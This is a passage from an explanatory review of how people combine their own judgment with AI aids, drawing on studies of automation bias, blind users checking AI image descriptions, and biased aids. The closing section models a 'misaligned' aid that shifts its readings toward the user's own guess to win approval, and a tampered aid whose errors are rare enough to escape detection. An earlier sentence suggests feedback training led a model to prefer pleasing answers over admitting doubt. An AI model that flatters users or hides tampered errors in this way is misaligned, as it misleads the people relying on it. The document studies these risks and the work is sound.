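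A person who combined both sources perfectly would do at least as well as the AI alone, because they could always give their own view no weight. Amin and colleagues express the benefit of showing someone an AI's advice as the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for misusing it, so the advice does harm when the penalty is larger.

Overlap here means the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In the fog, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an overlap of 0.25. The headset provides four times as much evidence as the eye, so at that overlap its evidence includes everything the eye provides. A wearer who ignores the overlap does worse than the headset alone once the correlation exceeds 0.31. Between 0.31 and 0.5, the eye still adds information, but this wearer loses more by double-counting than they gain from the eye.

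Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add trust to the model, as a number that multiplies the weight of the AI's evidence. A value of 1 gives the evidence its full strength. With real workers they estimated a value of 0.285, so the table applies that figure to the fog. Its last row is for a poor phone app with 20 cm of noise that takes 90% of its evidence from things the eye already sees:

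| Aid and shared evidence | Full trust, overlap ignored | Trust of 0.285, overlap ignored | Better source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset, no overlap | 4.5 cm | 5.4 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Headset, correlation 0.5 | 5.3 cm | 6.4 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Phone app, correlation 0.45 | 10.4 cm | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm |

Low trust alone is enough to make the wearer do worse than the headset. In Kong and colleagues' model, someone with a trust of 0.285 does worse than the AI whenever the AI's evidence is more than about 2.3 times as strong as their own, even if the two have no evidence in common. The headset's evidence is four times as strong as the wearer's. With the phone app, low trust is useful, because the app can barely help and a trusting wearer would count the same evidence twice. Kong and colleagues conclude that raising people's trust in an AI is not always an improvement. It helps when the AI is strong,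 but can do harm when the AI is weak and largely repeats what the person knows.

The estimate of 0.285 comes from ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The AI raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers using a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, scored 79.5%, while the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

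The low trust figure probably exaggerates the workers' mistake. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over up to 50 attempts, but the workers saw only one attempt and couldn't have known that rate. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, in which workers ignore overlap entirely. How much they took overlap into account is unclear because it was small, at about 0.2 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

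Amin and colleagues predict that if AI systems keep improving and people go on neglecting correlation, AI alone will eventually outperform any person who uses it. They assume that a better AI draws more evidence from the same pool, so its overlap with a person stays constant. The ChatBench results don't quite fit this assumption, since GPT-4o overlapped less with the workers than the smaller model did. The fact-checking study is still consistent with the prediction. When its economists replaced GPT-4o in their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of labour between people and AI was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

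Kong and colleagues also simulated how accurate the answers would be if workers judged better when to trust the AI. When a worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With the smaller model, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

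## Following the machine against one's own eyes

People who give good advice too little weight also follow bad advice, sometimes when their own eyes could have shown them the error. Psychologists call this overreliance on machines automation bias. An error of commission is acting on an aid's wrong output, such as braking for a beep on a visibly empty road. An error of omission is missing something because the aid missed it, such as driving on towards a visible car because the headset hasn't beeped.

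### Acting on a wrong output

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

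| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the study doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have misrated alone. The AI was also simulated, so the review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

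*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Extensive experience seems to have fully protected readers from the false marks in this study, though the groups were tiny.

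Experts can appear to depend on an aid more than they do. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, certified airport screeners agreed more often than students with an aid that was right 75% of the time, but only the students performed better with it. Screeners are better at spotting weapons, so they would agree with the aid's correct warnings more often even if they ignored it.

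Many people's own perception gives them little help in spotting AI-generated media. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) cites a review of 56 studies in which average accuracy at detecting deepfakes was 55.5%, where guessing would usually give 50%. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people saw 40 real and 40 synthetic faces, with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from other people. The guidance was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Among people given the AI guidance, those who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but trust in other people made no difference among those given the human guidance. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may have differed in other ways too.

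### Missing what the aid missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied omission in ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The readers' median detection rate for these 14 fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

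Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second when they read these cases with the AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47. The drop in detection was much larger, so some of it may have come from how readers judged things they had looked at.

The AI's false marks did not produce errors of commission. Of the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. In one such case, included in AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of ten readers wrongly marked something without the AI, and two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

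Readers would also have detected fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women if they had become less willing to report anything. Everyone read without the AI first, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from such a general change between the two rounds.

### Marks that draw the eye

A mark on an image shows people where to look, and they may then look less elsewhere. In a 1999 experiment, Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people search simulated terrain for military targets, with cues on a head-mounted or hand-held display. The cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

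AI support has a similar effect on where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. Concentrating on marked areas is efficient when the marks are accurate, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

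People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they say a target is present.

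Kunar tested students on mammograms into which she had pasted images of real cancers. Each student saw 1,000 images per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box correctly marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images, marked the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

Students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. But students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so a student who mistook the contents of a wrong box for a cancer got credit for finding the real one. Sensitivity (d′), which accounts for false alarms, was lowest with a wrong box. The sensitivity results fit better than the miss counts with the idea that a wrong mark draws attention away from the target.

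### Advice after a first look

Having people judge first should help if marks distract them or anchor their judgment. Kunar compared three ways of showing the boxes. In her first experiment, students missed 26% of cancers when the boxes appeared with the image, and 32% when they could ask for the boxes after a first answer. Their false alarm rate was lower when they could ask, at 17% compared with 30%. They asked on only 34% of trials.

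In Kunar's second experiment, a new group of students always gave a first answer before seeing the boxes. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. Kunar recommends this arrangement, which US regulators already required for this kind of software. The improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. Students took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only half a second over the second, so they were hardly searching again. They may have been accepting the misplaced box, which counted as a success in the scoring. When the box was right, judging first made them slightly worse, with 11% of cancers missed instead of 6%.

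Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs, and participants knew only that it could be wrong. In the first experiment, 80 people did about equally well whether they saw the AI's verdict at once or could request it. When it was optional, they requested it on 27% of pairs and tended to follow it. In the second, people could request a similarity score. They did so on 13% of pairs, mostly when they doubted the AI's verdict, and performed worse on those pairs.

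In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone, some with the AI's verdict on screen, and some by answering first and seeing the verdict only if it contradicted them. These are the shares of answers that agreed with the AI, calculated from the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report:

| Answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any verdict | 89% | 26% |
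| Final answer, after seeing any contradiction | 96% | 38% |
| Answer with the verdict on screen from the start | 94% | 28% |

A wrong verdict shown from the start barely raised the error rate, from 26% for people's unaided first answers to 28%. A wrong verdict shown only when a person's answer contradicted it raised the rate to 38%, because everyone who saw it had just given the right answer. People who had made the same mistake as the AI saw no verdict and had no reason to reconsider.

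Still, people were fairly good at judging when to accept an AI verdict that contradicted their own answer. They changed their answer in 59% of cases when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. Overall, they were right on 93.2% of pairs, compared with 92.3% when they saw the verdict from the start, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures for wrong verdicts are the least certain because each person saw only three per condition.

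### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how a single fault went unnoticed for more than 34 hours.

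About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and does not account for wind or current. The unit chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen in the chart room behind the officers' console. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship off course by an average of half a mile an hour.

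None of the checks the officers used was independent of the fault. An alarm sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS unit was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm could not sound. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took that position from the GPS unit.

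A separate radio navigation receiver, Loran-C, had the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two, because doing so should have revealed how far apart they really were.

The officers could also have checked the ship's position by eye. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where the electronic map showed the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by sight. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps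 the radar had not picked it up. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water straight ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes can't normally see. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. The ship ran aground at 22:25.

The officers used the map to interpret what they saw, and each sighting on its own had an innocent explanation. The system had worked well for three and a half years, which made those explanations more believable. The error therefore went unnoticed for a different reason than in the drift model earlier, where the eye adapts to the error. The NTSB included the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's inaction in its statement of the probable cause, along with poor training and poor equipment design.

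### Skill without the aid

Regular use of an aid might also weaken the skill people need to check it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the best-known study of this question, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI can mark possible ones on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI for some patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a statistically significant fall.

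Doctors may have come to search less actively, but the study was observational and the patients before and after were different people. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions that other factors, such as workload, might explain the result. The centres went from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors who used AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. That difference could be chance, but it is weak evidence that something besides unaided skill had changed.

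Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite in trainees, who did better in later colonoscopies if they had learned with AI. Their retrospective study covered only six doctors. Both results could be true, because a beginner may learn from the marks what to look for, while an expert may stop looking as hard. So far, the evidence for a loss of skill is one plausible but uncertain result.

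### Why people underuse some aids and follow others

The same behaviour can look like automation bias to a researcher who examines only the headset's errors and like underuse to one who measures overall accuracy. The wearer in the fog who shifts their criterion too little overrules many of the headset's correct verdicts. They also follow 43% of its wrong ones, whereas alone they would be wrong on only 23% of looks. Even the ideal wearer would follow most of the wrong verdicts, so following a wrong aid doesn't by itself show that someone trusts it too much.

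In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong rating a fifth of the time when the machine's suggested rating was right and four fifths of the time when it was wrong.

Partial trust can't explain everything, because the officers of the Royal Majesty dismissed much stronger evidence than a faint shape in fog. Whether people judge before or after seeing the advice doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Bartlett and McCarley's students saw the aid's answer before the dots, Zonca's participants answered before they saw any advice, and both groups underused it. Kunar, and Kokje and colleagues, found that showing the advice after a first answer instead of before it had small or mixed effects. But Fu and Hanaki cite a study in which physicians diagnosed best when the AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis.

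There is better evidence that workload and the visibility of errors matter. In an experiment the NTSB cites, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while automation watched for system faults. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the faults efficiently in both cases. But the Royal Majesty's officers had little to do in calm weather, so people can follow a faulty machine without a heavy workload. Carragher and Hancock's face matchers got no feedback and still underused their aid, so hiding an aid's errors isn't enough to make people follow it.

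When targets are rare, people miss more of those that a machine fails to mark. Kunar cites work by Drew and colleagues in which a wrong cue did more harm in such cases. But in Taib's study, readers missed many of the cancers that the AI had not marked, even though two thirds of the cases were cancers.

The explanation that best fits these studies is that people follow an aid when it saves them from searching. In the experiments with dots and faces, everything they needed was in front of them, so the aid spared them no search. A mammogram or a stretch of sea takes effort to search. Checking a mark takes one look at one place, but checking that nothing is missing means searching everywhere. That would explain why Taib's readers dismissed false marks yet missed unmarked cancers, and why radiologists in an earlier study ignored most of a computer's prompts.

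This rests on comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The simulated baggage search is a partial exception, because people had to search a cluttered bag and still made poor use of a 93% accurate aid. But the aid gave its diagnosis as text, so when it reported a knife, people still had to find it themselves.

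## Users who cannot check: blind and low-vision people and AI descriptions

People who cannot see the parked car have no visual estimate to average with the headset's. In the formula, the eye's noise is infinite and the headset's weight is 1, so if the headset reads 12 cm too far, their estimate is also 12 cm too far. Suppose a blind wearer knows only that cars on this street usually stand about 3 metres away, with a standard deviation of 50 cm. That knowledge acts as a very noisy cue and lowers the headset's weight only to 0.99. A 50 cm headset error would be no more noticeable to this wearer than an 11 cm error is to someone who sees the car through fog.

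Blind and low-vision people are often in this position when they ask an AI system to describe a photograph or read a label.

### High trust and uneven accuracy

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people, 13 blind and seven with low vision, an app that described whatever they photographed and answered questions about it. The participants used the app for two weeks in late 2024, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and produced 551 diary entries. The researchers compared the app's output with the photographs.

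The researchers had limited the opening descriptions to one sentence, and 91.8% of them contained nothing false. The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs. The app answered 56.6% of them correctly, gave some false information on 22.2% and refused to answer 10.8%. Most of the rest were partial answers and technical failures.

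Participants asked the app to read text more often than anything else. Of these 156 questions, 64 got a correct or partly correct answer and 54 got one with an error, so 46% of the readings participants heard contained an error. The errors were small and plausible, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 100 mg confused with 200 mg.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to prefer answers people like over admissions of doubt. A simpler reason may be that a one-sentence description can mention whatever is clearest in the photograph, while a question is about the detail the user needs, which may be small print on a curved bottle. Users also could not tell from the app's refusals whether text was legible, because it mostly refused when the content seemed sensitive and still gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable.

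Participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and only 26 of the 446 rated entries got one of the two lowest scores. Those low scores usually followed an error the participant discovered by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould. The app's answer was no, but a friend could see the mould. The ratings therefore reflect the errors people caught, which may be a small share of the errors the app made. Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers.

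Participants used the app to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens, even though the researchers had told them not to rely on it alone for critical decisions. The diaries don't show how often they acted on its descriptions without checking another source.

### Checks that work without sight

Two interview studies asked blind and low-vision people how they verify what an AI tells them. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people, and *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six. The studies share two authors and recruited mainly through the same organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

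The easiest check was background knowledge of the subject, which let one of Dey's participants catch a wrong measurement. But people mostly turn to the AI for things they don't know, and Dey and colleagues point out that background knowledge helps least in those cases, where checking matters most.

Other checks bring in new evidence, and their value depends on how independent that evidence is. One of Sakib's participants scans a can's barcode first and then checks whether the AI's description fits. The barcode doesn't depend on the model's reading of the label, so the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Touch is also independent, but it covers only what the hand can feel, such as the shape of a medicine bottle but not the dose. In Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, a blind participant heard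 one AI describe a medicine bottle as square and another as round, and remarked that holding the bottle would settle it.

Taking more photographs is a weaker check than it seems. Another of Sakib's participants takes three or four from different angles: "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." If the model misnamed an object in one photograph out of five and the errors were unrelated, it would be wrong three times in a row less than 1% of the time. A new angle gets rid of glare or a bad crop. But if the model confuses this kind of bottle with a vase, every photograph may produce the same mistake, and three matching answers are little better evidence than one.

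Asking a second AI system provides a more independent check than taking a second photograph, but not a fully independent one. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, all eight models failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs, before the researchers added OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. The share was 37% for reading text and 62% for counting. The models' wrong answers may differ, so a user who compared them might still notice a problem.

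Users also challenge the AI directly. A participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues heard from an app that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was actually $69.99. The app then gave the lower price, which was correct, but the researchers could not tell whether it had examined the photograph again or just agreed with the user.

When all of this fails, people ask someone sighted. Dey's participants said they kept financial, medical and navigation questions for a person, and one of Sakib's participants would double-check medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. That is sensible, but it requires knowing in advance which questions will matter. People also don't always do it, since participants in the diary study did ask an app about doses.

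### Partial sight is still a check

NavSight is a phone app that outlines or colours kerbs, pavements, cars and other objects in the live camera picture. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 12 people with low vision use it outdoors for about a week. All 12 noticed recognition errors by comparing the overlay with what they could see themselves. One saw the app mark a drinks bottle on the ground as a pole and ignore a nearby bench.

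This contrasts with the diary study, where people usually needed a sighted friend or a failed action to find an error. But to protect privacy, Wu and colleagues did not record the camera picture, so they can't say how many errors people missed. The software probably made many errors, since on test images of streets it failed to mark 79% of pedestrian crossings and 17% of cars.

The overlay could also hide visual evidence that it was wrong. Two participants reported that it sometimes coloured a step as part of the pavement, which concealed the change in height. Four people switched from solid colouring to outlines during the study because the colour covered the objects.

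In rain, the app and its users were prone to the same error. A wet kerb looks much like wet pavement to a person with low vision, and the software confused them too, so the app was least reliable when users were least able to compensate. By contrast, the participant who rated its accuracy highest found it of little use because it outlined obstacles he had already seen. The six people who carried a white cane used the cane alongside the app, and a cane can find cracks and uneven tiles in any light.

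### Blaming the photograph

People who discover an error may think they caused it. Sakib's participants often blamed their lighting or the distance of the camera, and one described the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". They may often be right, since photographs taken by blind people are frequently blurred or badly cropped. But the apps gave no specific feedback on what had gone wrong, and without it users can't tell whether the photograph or the app caused the error.

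People who blame an AI's mistake on poor lighting learn nothing about the model from it. Under Li and Steyvers's learning rule, their trust in the AI would not change.

Some of NavSight's users seemed to blame themselves when the app failed. Five had their own theories of why. One thought it worked better when she held the phone still, and two thought they had selected too many objects, so they changed how they used it. Two others could find no coherent explanation and trusted the app less. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few users, and nobody has measured how common self-blame is.

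### Showing people where descriptions disagree

Chen and colleagues tested whether software could do the comparing for the user. Their 15 participants, all blind or with light perception only, heard descriptions of nine images chosen for their difficulty, including a map, a bar chart and a poorly taken photograph of medication. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that might be wrong, guesswork or opinion.

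For three of the images, each person got a single description. For another three, they got a list of nine, made by running GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each. For the last three, software merged nine such descriptions into one text that kept the alternatives ("marble or glass or wood") and added a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
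|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims rightly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Guesswork rightly flagged, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The almost fivefold rise in flagged claims overstates the improvement, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one and so give people more to find. But the share of flags that were mistaken fell from 21% with one description to 11% with the merged text, so participants did not simply become suspicious of everything.

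With a single description, people had little except its style to judge it by, and they mostly flagged claims for lacking detail or being hedged. One participant judged a description of the bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, nearly all the flags were for claims on which the descriptions disagreed. Disagreement sometimes misled people. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it.

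The drop in perceived reliability was probably justified, since the images were hard for the models. The experiment had no easy images, so it can't show whether people would keep trusting reliable descriptions. One participant said the summary of agreements made her feel "pretty secure", but that summary would also include any error all three models shared.

### How reliable machine vision is now

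The models in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors are much better. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered each of its four questions correctly four times.

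If a model with a 3% error rate made its errors at random, it would get all 16 tries right in only about 61% of groups. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Asking again is therefore a weaker check for users, because a question that produced one error is likely to produce another. It can still help, since the top five models got at least one try right in practically every group, and a changed answer warns the user of a possible error.

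Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) similarly attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The best score for recognising text on the harder items of *HumanSightBench* was 45.3%.

Sighted helpers make mistakes too. On the quarter of Kelly's questions that the researchers used to write the variants, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try score on the full set. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment with questions such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%, though they answered different subsets.

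These percentages don't apply directly to blind people's photographs. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, which makes their test harder than everyday use, but they also removed ambiguous images.

Better models also give users less chance to learn how reliable the models are. If an AI is wrong on 3% of questions and the user checks one answer in ten, the user will find an error about once in 333 questions. At the diary study's rate of roughly 16 questions a week, the user would find one error every five months.

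### Conflicting evidence inside the model

The AI often gets text along with the picture, so it also has to combine cues before the user hears anything. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used the cue-conflict method of experiments like Ernst and Banks's. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. They reduced the reliability of the image by blurring it and of the passage by replacing words at random.

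The models' preferences shifted smoothly towards the clearer source, and a simple rule predicted them well:

preference for the text's answer = π + β(text) × e(text) + β(image) × e(image).

Here e is the evidence each source supplies on its own, in log-odds, and π is the model's leaning before it gets either. An observer who treated the sources as independent and used both at full strength would have both weights β equal to 1. The fitted rule explained 69 to 86% of the variation in preferences. Fixing the weights at 1 did clearly worse, as did always following the more confident source. The models therefore blend the two sources, as people do with sight and touch, but with biased weights. The weight on text was 0.56 to 1.45 times the weight on the image, depending on the model and the type of image.

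How much a source contributes to the answer depends on the strength of its evidence as well as the weight a model gives it. With clear inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because a passage states its answer while a picture needs interpreting. On real-world scenes, one model, Qwen3.5, gave text about two thirds of the image's weight, but the text's evidence was 2.9 times as strong, so the text still contributed nearly twice as much to the answer.

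A blind user hears only the blended result, with no sign that the sources conflicted. This resembles forced fusion, except that the separate cues are lost inside the model rather than in the user's perception. The user's own words may be one of those cues. If a question suggests a price of $69.99, a model that relies heavily on text could confirm that price whatever the label showed. Barua and colleagues tested written passages, not leading questions, so whether this happened with the dog bed is a guess.

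## Aids that mislead, by attack or by training

A headset may overstate the distance to a car by 10 cm because its maker set the zero point wrongly, because somebody tampered with it, or because its training rewarded something other than accuracy. The wearer misjudges the distance in each case, but a record of the readings would look quite different depending on the cause.

A biased aid errs in a consistent direction because of a problem such as a faulty sensor or lopsided training data, and nobody intends the error or gains from it. A compromised aid is one that somebody other than the user has altered for their own ends, and that person can make its errors as small and rare as they like. A misaligned aid works as it was trained or designed to, without faults or tampering, but its training or design rewarded something other than accurate beliefs, such as users' approval or an advertiser's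 sales.

Suppose that each time the wearer in the fog looks, they say their own estimate aloud, then write it down next to the headset's reading. Suppose also that users rated the misaligned headset more highly when it agreed with them, and that it now moves its reading halfway towards the estimate the wearer has just spoken.

| Headset | Average gap | Spread of the gap | Effect on the wearer's combined estimate |
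|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 cm | 11.2 cm | Noise of 4.5 cm |
| Biased: always reads 10 cm too far | 10 cm | 11.2 cm | 8 cm too far on every look |
| Compromised: adds 10 cm on one look in 50 | 0.2 cm | 11.3 cm | 8 cm too far on those looks |
| Misaligned: moves halfway towards the wearer's guess | 0 cm | 5.6 cm | Noise of 6.3 cm |

Sixteen comparisons would expose the biased headset, but exposing the compromised one at two standard errors would take about 12,500. When it matters, the compromised headset's 10 cm error is within the normal gap between headset and wearer. The misaligned headset agrees with the wearer twice as closely as the accurate one does, so it looks better. But the wearer would do better to copy the accurate headset's reading, with its 5 cm of noise, than to average their own estimate with the misaligned headset's.

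The wearer's own estimates scatter by 10 cm, so the gap between them and any independent source must scatter by at least that much. Here the gap scatters by only 5.6 cm, so the headset isn't independent of the wearer. This doesn't show why, because glare or fog that misled both sources in the same way could also reduce the scatter.

### Biased aids and the judgments people keep

A biased aid can change how people judge even when they are not looking at its output. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The same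 kind of network trained on the correct labels was 96% accurate, with almost no bias.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When individual answers are hard to predict, favouring the more common one improves accuracy. Glickman and Sharot checked this with two artificial sets of labels, both 53% "sad". A network trained on otherwise correct labels kept a bias of 3 points. One trained on random labels classified every set of faces as sad, which is the best guess when the faces carry no information about the label.

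Another 50 people judged faces alone and then did 300 trials with the biased network. On each trial they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, went from 51% "sad" in the first block to 61% in the last. Three more groups of 50 saw either the network's answers or other people's, with true or false labels:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in their own "sad" answers |
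|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label mostly determined how often people deferred. How much bias they picked up also depended on the answers themselves, because the network's answers leaned further towards "sad" than people's did.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots moved to the right. One algorithm was always right. A second overestimated by about 25 points, and a third was right on average but noisy, with the same typical error as the biased one. Participants gave their own estimate and chose how much weight the algorithm should get before they saw its answer. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 beforehand. The other two algorithms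 had no significant effect on bias, and the accurate one reduced people's typical error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a follow-up with more trials, 50 people developed a bias of about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the measured influence was the same.

It isn't clear that the dots looked any different to the participants. They may have learned to add a little to each answer, which would be reasonable when every trial ends with the answer of a supposedly competent algorithm. Glickman and Sharot make the same point about learning from an AI that seems superior. They never removed the algorithm permanently, and they leave open how long the bias lasts.

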